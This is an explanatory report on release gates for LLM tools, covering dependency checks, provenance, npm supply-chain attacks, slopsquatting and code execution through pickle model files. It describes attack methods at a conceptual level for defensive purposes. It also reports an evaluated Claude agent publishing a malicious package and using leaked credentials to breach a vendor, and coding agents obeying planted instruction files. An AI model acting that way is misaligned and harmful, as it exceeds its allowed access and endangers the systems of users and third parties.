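# Release gates for LLM tools: evaluation scorecards and supply-chain checks

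## What is in an LLM tool, and what is a release gate?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to the text it receives. An LLM tool is an application built around such a model, for example a coding aid or an assistant that answers customers' questions. The tool also includes prompts, software packages, connected services and settings, most of which come from people outside the team that puts it together. A release gate is a checkpoint that a version of the tool must pass before people use it. It uses checks on where the components came from and what they contain, along with tests of how the assembled tool behaves.

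Before language models existed, software teams already put quality gates into their delivery pipelines, and open-source developers already spoke of a supply chain, meaning everything between the source code one person writes and the program another person runs. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to language models. It defines a network of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and the dependencies between them. An application that depends on a model, for example, may inherit the model's vulnerabilities and biases. For quality assurance, the paper lists unit tests and code review for open-source software. For language models, it lists performance evaluation, bias assessment and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an attacker would. An LLM tool needs both sets of checks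 because it contains ordinary software as well as a model.

### The components of a small tool

A company's internal help-desk assistant is one example of an LLM tool. When an employee types a question, the program searches the company's manuals, puts the passages it finds into a prompt with the question, and sends the prompt to a model, which writes the answer. If the problem needs a technician, the model can open a ticket. The table lists the components of such an assistant, largely following the general anatomy of AI systems in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026).

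| Component | Its job in the assistant | Who controls it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Writes answers on a provider's machines | The provider | The provider alters the model or its serving software behind the same address |
| Downloaded model (the alternative) | Writes answers on the company's machines | The publisher, then the company once it has a copy | The company fetches a new file or compresses the old one |
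| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights that fits a downloaded model to the company's vocabulary | Whoever trained it | Someone retrains it, or swaps the model underneath |
| Prompts | Tell the model its task and the form of its answers | Mostly the assistant's developers | Someone edits a text file |
| Packages | Supply ready-made code for searching, networking and calling the model | Outside maintainers | A maintainer publishes a release, of the package or of something it needs |
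| Retrieval index | Makes the manuals searchable | The company | Staff edit the manuals or rebuild the index |
| Tool server | Offers the "open a ticket" function to the model | The ticketing vendor or the company | Its operator rewrites the function or its description |
| Container image | Bundles the program with its system libraries | The publisher of the base image, then the company | The company rebuilds on a patched base |

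The hosted model is the component the company controls least. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the address that customers call stays the same. It cites a measurement that the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. It also cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, which included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. A change in behaviour that no announced version explains is called behavioural drift.

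A downloaded model doesn't change until someone replaces it, but it carries other risks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model repository can include code that runs when the model loads, and that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. A check on the base model alone would therefore miss the adapter.

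Some components also work only with one specific other component. Developers train an adapter against one exact base model, and its behaviour on any other version is undefined. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers for searching, and the retrieval index built from those numbers works only with that model. If the company upgrades the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the assistant retrieves worse passages and raises no error. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no package manager records or enforces such pairings.

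### How much software stands behind it

Cesarano and Monperrus also measured how large the software side of an AI system can become. They listed the roles that a complete system has to fill, from training orchestrator to model registry, and asked a language model to propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The final list had 48 projects, with at least one for every role, each fixed to a released version.

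The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Package managers resolve these to 11,508 transitive dependencies, which are packages that a computer installs because another package needs them. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages they depend on contain 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Operators who chose these projects therefore also got nearly four lines of package code for each line of project code.

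The 11,508 packages make up a reference stack that the paper describes as "representative rather than exhaustive", and the figure is not an estimate for an average product. The stack runs from data collection through training to serving, and a team that calls a hosted model would install none of the training software. The figure is also too low for the stack itself, because it omits the transitive dependencies of components written in C or C++ and anything a program needs only while running, such as GPU drivers.

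The count also covers only software, but a model's supply chain includes datasets and other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces these with ModSleuth, a system in which an AI agent reads a model's technical report, model card and code, notes every upstream model or dataset, and repeats the search for each of those. ModSleuth records a dependency only when a passage from an official source supports it. It found 1,060 dependencies across four well-documented releases, in chains of up to eight steps. The mathematics data behind one model, SmolLM3, led back through a classifier to something under Meta's Llama licence. In several cases, the developers had not known of a dependency. The paper treats the total as a lower bound because ModSleuth can find only documented dependencies, so a model with a short list may simply be poorly documented.

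### Components one can read, and components one has to run

The help-desk team could in principle read its prompts, code and container files and work out what they do, but it cannot do this with the model. Cesarano and Monperrus make this the main division among components. The components they call symbolic, which this report calls readable, set out their behaviour in explicit instructions. They include code, prompt templates, configuration and container images. Trained components include model weights, adapters and compressed copies of a model. Their behaviour is stored in numbers shaped by data and chance during training, so inspecting the files does not reveal how they will act.

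With ordinary software, an outsider can check for tampering by compiling the same source in the same environment and comparing the result with the published file bit for bit. This check doesn't work for a trained model, because two honest training runs produce different weights. Graphics processors finish their work in varying order, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over millions of steps. An attacker who controls the training machines could therefore publish a doctored model with valid signatures, and nobody could expose it by repeating the run. Cesarano and Monperrus trace four wider gaps, in verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability, to the same cause.

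A release gate needs both inspection and testing. Inspection can find a known flaw in a package, or a prompt that gives the tool too much authority, but someone has to run the model to see how it behaves. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that a file can be exactly the one its publisher released and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger. The tests also have to run on the assembled tool, because guardrails, the filters around a model, may block or rewrite its answers and make results for the model alone a misleading guide to the assistant.

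The division between what can be read and what must be tested is not clean. Anyone can read a prompt, but its effect depends on the model that receives it, and a prompt that worked last month may fail after a model update. A person could read any one line of code but not hundreds of millions of them, so in practice a scanner looks for known patterns. Tests can also miss problems, because a backdoor will not activate if the test suite never contains its trigger.

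### Knowing which file is which

Inspecting and testing a component is of little use if a different one later runs, and a matching name does not guarantee that the two are the same. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for protecting software on its way from source to user. Its *Terminology* distinguishes a package name, which can refer to different files over time, from a package artifact, which is a file that does not change. A registry maps names to artifacts, so anyone who can change a registry entry can change what everyone downstream installs.

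Engineers handle this with digests, pinning and bills of materials. A digest is a short value computed from a file's exact bytes; in practice, any change to the file changes the digest. Pinning fixes a dependency to an exact version or, more strictly, to a digest, so that it cannot change unnoticed. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. It is called an SBOM when it covers software and an AIBOM when it includes models and data.

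Provenance is the record of which source, build process and identity produced a file. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, tied to the file's digest. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines it as authenticated, machine-readable metadata. The statement may give the file's provenance or report that a scanner found no problems in it. Because the signature covers the digest, nobody can reuse one file's clean report for another.

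Formal standards already cover some of this. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires developers to publish digests for the model components they share. It also requires both developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect. It only recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives.

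Customers can't compute a digest of a hosted model because they never hold the model file. They can pin the model only by choosing a dated version, if the provider sells one. ETSI recommends but does not require that developers offer versioned access and previews of coming changes.

### The gate and its three outcomes

A release gate compares the evidence about a particular version of a tool or component with rules written beforehand, then admits, blocks, or quarantines that version. A quarantined version stays out of use until someone supplies the missing evidence or a person decides whether to admit it.

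Tan and colleagues describe a release gate for model files, packages and the like. It first checks the file format and blocks loading methods that could run hidden code. It then verifies signatures and provenance where they exist, and scans the packages and the file. An organisation with monitoring software may add observations from a trial run. Whatever the outcome, the gate writes a record for audit.

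In one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a format that allows code to run when the model is loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, such as by repackaging the model in a safe format. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and it tries to reach the network, the gate blocks it.

Quarantine matters because evidence is usually incomplete. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, which found provenance information widely incomplete and seldom signed. A gate that could only admit or block would have to refuse much of what is available or let it in unexamined. Quarantine takes staff time, since people have to review whatever the gate holds back. Tan and colleagues do not yet know how much, because their position paper includes a plan for measuring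 delay and false alarms but no results.

### The maker's gate and the adopter's gate

A tool may have to pass more than one gate before it reaches users. The maker applies one before release, and the adopter applies another before deployment. The ETSI standard requires both. Developers must test whatever they release, and the organisations that deploy it, called System Operators, must test it again with the developers' support. Both must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so an adopter cannot rely on the maker's published results instead of testing. One organisation can be both maker and adopter, as with the company that makes the help-desk assistant but adopts its model and packages.

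*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a maker's gate for an internal marketing assistant, which went through 38 evaluation runs over more than 20 releases in four weeks. Each run tested the new build on a set of scenarios, which grew from 59 to 133 over the period, and the gate returned a decision to promote, hold or roll back. Two early builds received a rollback decision. The numbers do not transfer to other tools because they come from one application, with thresholds tuned to its own history, but the case shows that a small team can run such a gate on every release.

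Unlike the maker, an adopter usually cannot see the source or repair a fault, but it knows its own requirements, which no provider's benchmark covers. Chishti and colleagues base their adopter's gate on those requirements. For a coding assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be in valid format, and a security audit must find no violations. They only partly acknowledge a weakness of this gate when the model is hosted. If the provider changes the model without changing its address, the new behaviour reaches users before the adopter can test it. The adopter can discover the change only by repeating its tests, and can then switch to a fallback if it has kept one.

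### Two things called scorecards

Listing the measured results beside Chishti's three requirements would produce an evaluation scorecard, which is a table of test results on how a tool behaves, each compared with a threshold fixed beforehand. The scorecard in Maiorano's gate has five rows, including a safety pass rate that must reach 95%. The word "scorecard" is also used in software security, where OpenSSF Scorecard, a program from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates how securely maintainers run a software project. The resulting project-health score reflects the people and procedures behind a package and involves no test of any LLM tool.

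A tool can pass its supply-chain checks and fail its evaluation, or the reverse. The help-desk assistant might use impeccably maintained packages and still invent company policy. It might also answer every test question correctly while one of its packages sends passwords to an attacker. Early in 2026, a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package for calling models, stole cloud credentials this way.

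## How do dependency checks decide whether a software package may enter?

A dependency check compares an attribute of a package, such as its digest or publisher, with a trusted record. Each comparison catches a different kind of failure, so a gate runs several on every update and can block or quarantine the package at any of them.

Suppose the help-desk assistant is written in JavaScript, and its developers want to update its search package from version 2.3 to 2.4. They download packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. PyPI is the equivalent for Python. The table shows the seven checks the update goes through.

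| Check | What the gate compares | What it can catch | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree | The packages that 2.4 needs with those that 2.3 needed | A new or unexpected transitive dependency | Whether any of the packages is safe |
| Lockfile | The versions about to enter with the versions on record | A version change that nobody reviewed | A bad version already on record |
| Digest | The downloaded file with the digest on record | A file that someone swapped or damaged later | A file that was malicious from the start |
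| Vulnerability lookup | Names and versions with published advisories | Flaws that someone has reported | Unreported flaws and new malware |
| Malware scan | The code and its actions with suspicious patterns | Malware that resembles earlier malware | Malware with a good disguise or a delay |
| Signature and provenance | The recorded signer, repository and build with the expected ones | A release from outside the approved build | Malicious source that went through the approved build |
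| Minimum release age | The publication time with the current time | Malware that other people find during the wait | Malware that stays hidden for longer |

### From a version range to exact files

A project usually accepts a range of versions of a package. For example, the assistant's configuration might accept version 2.3 of the search package or any later 2.x release. The package manager resolves the dependency tree by picking a version that fits, reading which packages that version requires, and repeating the search for each of those until no new packages appear. The result can change from one day to the next because maintainers keep publishing new versions.

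A lockfile fixes which package versions are installed. npm's lockfile lists every package in the dependency tree with its exact version, download address and digest. When the team installs from the lockfile, npm fetches the listed versions, computes each file's digest, and stops if one does not match. For Python, Mozilla.ai's guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a setting that makes the installer refuse any package without a matching digest.

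Before accepting a new lockfile, the team should compare its dependency tree with the old one, because an update can add packages. In May 2026, attackers published altered versions of packages from TanStack, a family of web-development tools. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the altered versions had an extra dependency, hosted on GitHub instead of npm, that started the malware during installation. A reviewer who compared the two trees could have noticed the extra dependency.

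A supplier's bill of materials may not be enough for this comparison. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies, who complained that bills of materials list direct dependencies but not transitive ones. One practitioner said that running an analysis tool on the software sometimes worked better.

The team also has to collect the packages without running them. An npm package can include install scripts, which run automatically on any machine that installs it. Developers can switch these scripts off, but a dependency that npm fetches from a Git repository can still run code during installation, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). GitHub added an option to refuse such dependencies, but the default still allows them so that existing projects keep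 working.

A matching digest shows only that the file being installed is the one the team recorded. If that file was already malicious when the team recorded it, every later installation will still pass the check. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes unused-imports, a malicious npm package with a name similar to a genuine tool's. It still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had put a security hold on it. DZone suggests that AI tools may still have been recommending it, or that projects may have recorded it in their lockfiles before the hold.

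The digest also doesn't show whether the package matches its public source code. In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the source on GitHub was clean while the files on PyPI were malicious. Mozilla.ai therefore recommends unpacking the most important packages and comparing them with the source.

### Known vulnerabilities and new malware

The gate next looks up each package name and version from the lockfile in databases of reported vulnerabilities. The practitioners at the summit used several, including Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), the GitHub Advisory Database and the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. An advisory usually gives the range of affected versions and the first version with a fix. If version 2.4 of the search package falls within an affected range, the gate can block it and report the fixed version.

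A matched vulnerability may sit in a function that the assistant never calls, so a match does not prove that the assistant is at risk. Security engineers call this issue reachability. When the practitioners complained to suppliers about vulnerable dependencies, the suppliers often replied that nobody could reach or exploit the flaw, and the practitioners lacked good tools for checking that claim. A gate that blocks on every match can therefore delay harmless updates and wear out the staff who review them. Most companies at the summit focused on high and critical vulnerabilities.

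The lookup works much less well against malware. A vulnerability is usually a mistake in code that many people may use for years before a researcher reports it. Malware is planted deliberately, often in a release only minutes old, so it may not yet be in OSV or similar databases, which list malicious packages only after someone reports them.

A malicious package can go more than a week without an advisory. In September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an npm package that contains a tool server. The release carried GHAPPIER, a loader that fetches and starts other malware. When the security company CloudSEK published its findings 11 days later, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory for the release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. Looking up the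 package in either database during those 11 days would have turned up no warning.

Some malware stays out of the databases for far longer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that one malicious npm campaign went unnoticed for about two years.

### Scanning for malicious code

A malware scanner can detect a malicious package that nobody has reported by searching it for suspicious features, such as a new install script, disguised code or commands that read password files. It may also run the package in an isolated environment and record which files and network addresses the package uses. GitHub, which owns npm, has added malware scanning to npm's staged publishing, an optional procedure in which a maintainer approves a release before it becomes public. GitHub announced in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations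 for npm* (2026) that maintainers can approve a staged package only after the scan has finished.

No scanner can be right about every program. One participant at the summit compared scanning packages to the halting problem. No general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The comparison doesn't show how well an imperfect scanner works on real packages. The practitioners knew of heuristics but of no reliable automatic method. These were opinions, and the summit did not measure any scanner's detection or false-alarm rate.

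A gate's owner needs both rates before letting a scanner block packages by itself. Even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of work in a large dependency tree. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean packages, scanning the 11,508 transitive dependencies in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack would give a team about 115 false alarms to investigate.

Attackers also time their malware to evade short trial runs. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a group of at least 19 npm packages that steal some credentials immediately but wait 48 to 96 hours before they start to spread. A trial run of a few minutes would reveal only the credential theft. The GHAPPIER loader, one line in a 99-kilobyte file, ran when a user started the tool server, so a scanner that only installed the package would have detected no malicious action.

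A trial run of a package can cause harm if the scanner's machine holds passwords or keys. In 2026, a Claude Mythos 5 agent that Anthropic was evaluating published a malicious package to PyPI after reading setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent dependency. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. A security scanner that installed the package exposed credentials, which the agent then used to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

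A person can also read the changes between two versions. GitLab's *Supply Chain Security for Open Source Dependencies and Libraries* asks the company's security engineers to do this for Ruby packages, balancing the time it takes against the urgency of the update. GitLab's comparison tool leaves out JSON and YAML files as noise. A team that used the same filter for npm would hide the JSON file where packages declare their install scripts. In May 2026, attackers who altered Mistral AI's npm packages put their install command in that file.

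### How a package gets its signature and provenance

A scan examines what is in a package, while signatures and provenance help establish who published it and how they built it. For years, npm maintainers could publish with a token, a secret string that never had to expire. Anyone who stole the token could publish malicious versions in the maintainer's name. According to The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), npm revoked these tokens in December 2025 and encourages maintainers to use trusted publishing instead, in which a build service proves its identity for each release so the maintainer doesn't have to store a secret.

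A release through trusted publishing goes through these steps when the project uses GitHub's build service:

1. The maintainer registers a policy with npm. It names the source repository and the workflow file, a script of build steps, that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token containing details of the run, such as the repository and workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the policy. If they match, npm gives the workflow a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
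4. The workflow computes the package's digest and writes an attestation in the widely used in-toto format. This has a subject, which is the file's name and digest, and a predicate, which is the claim about that file. In a provenance attestation, the predicate contains the repository, the commit (the exact saved state of the source) and the build process.
5. The workflow creates a temporary signing key. Sigstore, a free public signing service, checks the identity token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the workflow. The workflow signs the attestation, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
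6. The adopter's gate computes the digest again, checks the signature against the certificate and the log, and compares the recorded repository and workflow with the ones it expects.

npm produces the provenance automatically for trusted publishers, but GitHub (2025) notes that packages from private source repositories don't get it.

SLSA grades the build process behind the provenance. At Build Level 1, provenance exists, but a producer could easily forge it. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, so a developer cannot simply write it on a laptop. Build Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot influence another and the project's own build steps cannot reach the signing key. Producers typically assess their own level, and the practitioners at the summit warned that these claims can be misleading or invented.

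### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer controlled the identity in the certificate. Valid provenance also shows that the build service recorded a particular repository, commit and workflow for the file. Neither rules out malicious source code or a workflow started by someone without permission.

Attackers exploited this at least four times between May and September 2026. In the TanStack attack, they planted a poisoned file in a cache that several workflows shared, then took an identity token from the memory of the project's build machine. They published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages without stealing an npm token, and the packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. That level is supposed to stop one build from influencing another, but the label did not guarantee that the isolation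 had worked. GitHub has since limited how less trusted workflows can change a shared cache.

On June 1, attackers published at least 32 malicious packages under Red Hat's name. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that they had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to bypass code review. They placed a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of a project's code. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm's policy specified the workflow's filename but accepted it from any branch. The provenance record correctly listed the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. An adopter could have caught this attack by requiring releases to come from Red Hat's usual branch.

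The same rule would have failed in August, when someone took over the account behind keyv, a caching package with about 127 million weekly downloads. The attacker put malicious code directly on the main branch and published it with valid provenance. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours by stealing publishing tokens from the machines that installed it. The GHAPPIER attacker could also change the main branch, and edited three lines so that any change to that branch would start a release. CloudSEK recommends an alert for changes to the conditions that start a release workflow. In the GHAPPIER attack, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

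Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived publishing secret that an attacker could steal. Mozilla.ai's guide claims that trusted publishing eliminates the kind of attack that hit LiteLLM, but the TanStack, Red Hat and GHAPPIER attackers all published through it after gaining control of an account or a build.

InfoQ (2026) describes trusted and staged publishing as optional and unevenly adopted, so missing provenance is not suspicious by itself. A practical rule for the gate is to quarantine an update that lacks provenance when earlier versions had it. The change might be innocent, or someone might have published from outside the usual build. Attackers can still try to publish that way because maintainers can create npm tokens that last 90 days and skip the second login check.

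### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

npm's trusted publishing also had a flaw in the way it matched a token with a policy. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the token. In The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Bloom's Golan Myers compares this to a lock that "checks the address on the door rather than who owns the house". npm ignored the permanent number until the first successful release from the repository.

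Suppose a maintainer named Alice registers the repository alice/search as a trusted publisher for her npm package but never publishes from it. She later renames her account, so the name alice/search becomes available. An attacker registers that name, creates a workflow file with the expected filename and runs it. GitHub issues a genuine token for alice/search, the token matches npm's policy, and the attacker can publish a new version of Alice's package without stealing a credential. The release also gets valid provenance, which names the attacker's repository.

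Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million total downloads. It demonstrated the attack on a package and repositories its researchers controlled. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) adds that GitHub already retires the names of some popular repositories when their owners rename or delete an account, which protected other packages.

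BoostSecurity credits Tal Skverer with first disclosing the problem of recycled names in February 2025. That disclosure concerned the identity tokens that GitHub workflows use to reach other services. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identity field that cloud providers check, because the new owner of an old name might otherwise gain access to someone else's resources. Bloom reported npm's version of the problem on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later.

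GitHub announced a fix on October 2. New trusted-publishing policies now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses them to publish successfully, and the first release ties the policy to the repository's permanent identity. This gives an attacker less time to claim an unused name, but GitHub did not say in its statement whether policies used to publish before the change received the same protection. Bloom also says npm's connection with GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

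Bloom has not published the names of the affected packages, so adopters can't look them up. Help Net Security suggests checking that a package's provenance names the expected repository. But in Alice's case, the attacker's repository has the name that an adopter may have on file. A gate can avoid npm's mistake by comparing the permanent number where the provenance includes it.

### Waiting before an update enters

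A minimum release age is a waiting period for new versions. If the team sets it to seven days, the gate holds version 2.4 of the search package for a week after publication. The team relies on registries, security companies and other users to find any malware in the meantime.

The wait works well against malware that others find quickly. The malicious GHAPPIER release was the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds, and the package that the Claude agent published was available for about an hour. A one-day wait would have kept both out, but not the npm campaign that went unnoticed for two years. Malware that delays its second stage by up to four days could also outlast a short wait, particularly if nobody recognises the first stage.

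Waiting is risky when the update fixes a serious flaw. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability in version 2.3 and version 2.4 repairs it, a seven-day rule leaves the assistant exposed for up to seven more days. A waiting rule can also delay recovery from a malware attack. CloudSEK advised users of the GHAPPIER package to move to version 0.2.22, but under a strict waiting rule, a team that had already installed the malicious 0.2.21 would have needed an exception or a safe older version to return to.

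A security fix needs evidence from someone other than the publisher to skip the wait of several days, because an attacker can describe any release as urgent. The gate could require an independently reviewed advisory that names version 2.4 as the fix, and a person could read the changes before admitting the release. The digest, scan and provenance checks can still run, since they don't depend on the wait.

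### Packages that coding agents choose

A coding agent, rather than a developer, may have chosen the package. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands, including commands that install packages. From data on dozens of organisations, Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. Help Net Security reports that usually no one reviews these packages or their maintainers.

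Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* summarises a study in which 16 models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 19.7% of the suggested packages did not exist, with rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) found rates from 0.22% to 46%, depending on the model.

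Invented names are often predictable. When the first study's researchers repeated a request ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, note which false names recur, and register them. npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, but this does little against a name that combines the names of two real packages. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered one such name, react-codeshift, after finding that real agents were trying to run it.

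The 19.7% figure is a poor guide to how often a 2026 agent invents a package name. The study first appeared in June 2024, so it tested older models, and many agents can now check a registry before they install anything. TrendAI says such checks reduce invented packages but do not eliminate them. Checking that a name exists also stops helping once an attacker has registered that name. The gate needs further evidence, such as the age of the project or a link from a source the team trusts. GitLab's reviewers ask whether a project is more than 90 days old.

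Official documentation can contain false names too. Researchers searched 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors for files that help AI agents read a website. On 120 of the domains, these files pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless test packages. Within an hour, a Fortune 500 company's system had installed one, and a few dozen more installations followed. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that the same research also found a case where someone had already used an unclaimed name from clerk.com's documentation to distribute real malware. It is unclear whether the malware infected anyone.

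Attackers can also write their own instructions for the agent. In tests by the company Forever Security, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts after reading a planted instruction file.

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers made real packages that looked legitimate and useful to developers of cryptocurrency software, and put the malware in those packages' dependencies. Researchers at the security company ReversingLabs tracked more than 60 packages and over 300 versions across seven months. They attribute the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean state-sponsored group. According to DZone, the attackers wrote package descriptions and documentation specifically to make coding agents recommend the packages.

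One of these packages, @validate-sdk/v2, entered an autonomous trading agent in February 2026. It posed as a validation tool but stole secrets and gave the attackers access to cryptocurrency wallets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, co-authored the commit that added it. A co-author label is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who makes a commit can write one. The attackers in the TanStack campaign used a Claude email address as the author when they uploaded stolen data. Even if Claude did help with the commit, the label does not show whether the model or a person chose the package.

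@validate-sdk/v2 would have passed a check that the package exists, and a vulnerability database would not have listed it until someone reported it. Resolving the full dependency tree would at least have shown the hidden dependencies to a scanner or reviewer. The attackers kept replacing those dependencies, so a team would have needed to repeat the checks at each update.

Agents install packages on developers' machines long before the finished tool reaches its release gate, so some organisations check packages when they are downloaded. One company at the summit lets developers choose freely but examines each package the first time someone requests it. It serves later requests from a stored copy, which it rescans periodically. Mozilla.ai recommends a stricter approach, a private mirror that offers only approved versions. If an agent requests an invented package name, the mirror returns an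 error, even if an attacker has registered that name on npm.

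## How are model files, tool servers and agent skills checked?

Package checks miss some of the ways other components can do harm. A model file can run code when a program loads it, and its weights can contain harmful behaviour that no code scanner can detect. Text from a tool server or an agent skill goes into the model's input, and the model can treat it as an instruction.

### Why loading a model file can run code

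Suppose the help-desk team wants to replace its hosted model with one downloaded from Hugging Face. The file contains the model's weights, large arrays of numbers that a program has to rebuild in memory. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the common model-building library PyTorch saves weights by default in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions, which Python carries out with a small interpreter. Most of the instructions create values or combine them. Others import a Python function by name and call it, because some objects need a function to rebuild them. Whoever writes the file chooses the function. A simple attack described by Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, works like this:

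1. An instruction called GLOBAL imports `posix.system`, a function that runs operating-system commands.
2. Further instructions supply the attacker's command as the function's argument.
3. An instruction called REDUCE calls the function, and the command runs.

The command runs during loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, and it has whatever access the loading program has.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers in the arrays. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. Hugging Face reports that the security company Trail of Bits has audited safetensors. GGUF, a format often used for compressed language models, also had no known way to run code when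 *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 formats.

Safetensors protects only the weights. The team also needs code that defines the model's structure, and if that code comes from an untrusted source, the original risk returns. Model repositories can also contain other files. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. A gate should therefore check every file in the repository.

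A format that looks like plain data can also be unsafe if the loader treats some of the data as commands. Keras, another model-building library, describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack using a Keras file that names Python's command-running function where a layer should be. Keras called the function even with its "safe mode" on. The researchers found six such flaws in Keras and a similar library, Skops. Keras has since fixed its three, but Google's security team told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

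Pickle remains common, though new models seem to use it less. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study included old repositories and identified pickle only by file extension.

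A team that has to use a pickle file can load it through a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 clean ones. Some libraries switch it off because their own models use functions that are not on the list. PickleBall, the researchers' alternative, creates a separate list for each library from that library's source code. It also blocked every malicious model, along with 51 clean ones.

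### What model scanners catch and miss

A model scanner examines a file without loading it. It reads the pickle instructions, notes which functions they would import, and compares the names with a list. ModelScan, from Protect AI, mainly uses a list of dangerous functions. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses a list of safe ones and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods.

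MALHUG, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, also examines what the code does. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the scripts that some datasets run when a program loads them.
2. It unpacks the model files and turns their instructions into readable Python without running them.
3. It traces how data moves through the code, for example from a computer's stored settings to a network connection.
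4. It searches for known malicious patterns, such as commands that give an outsider control of the machine.

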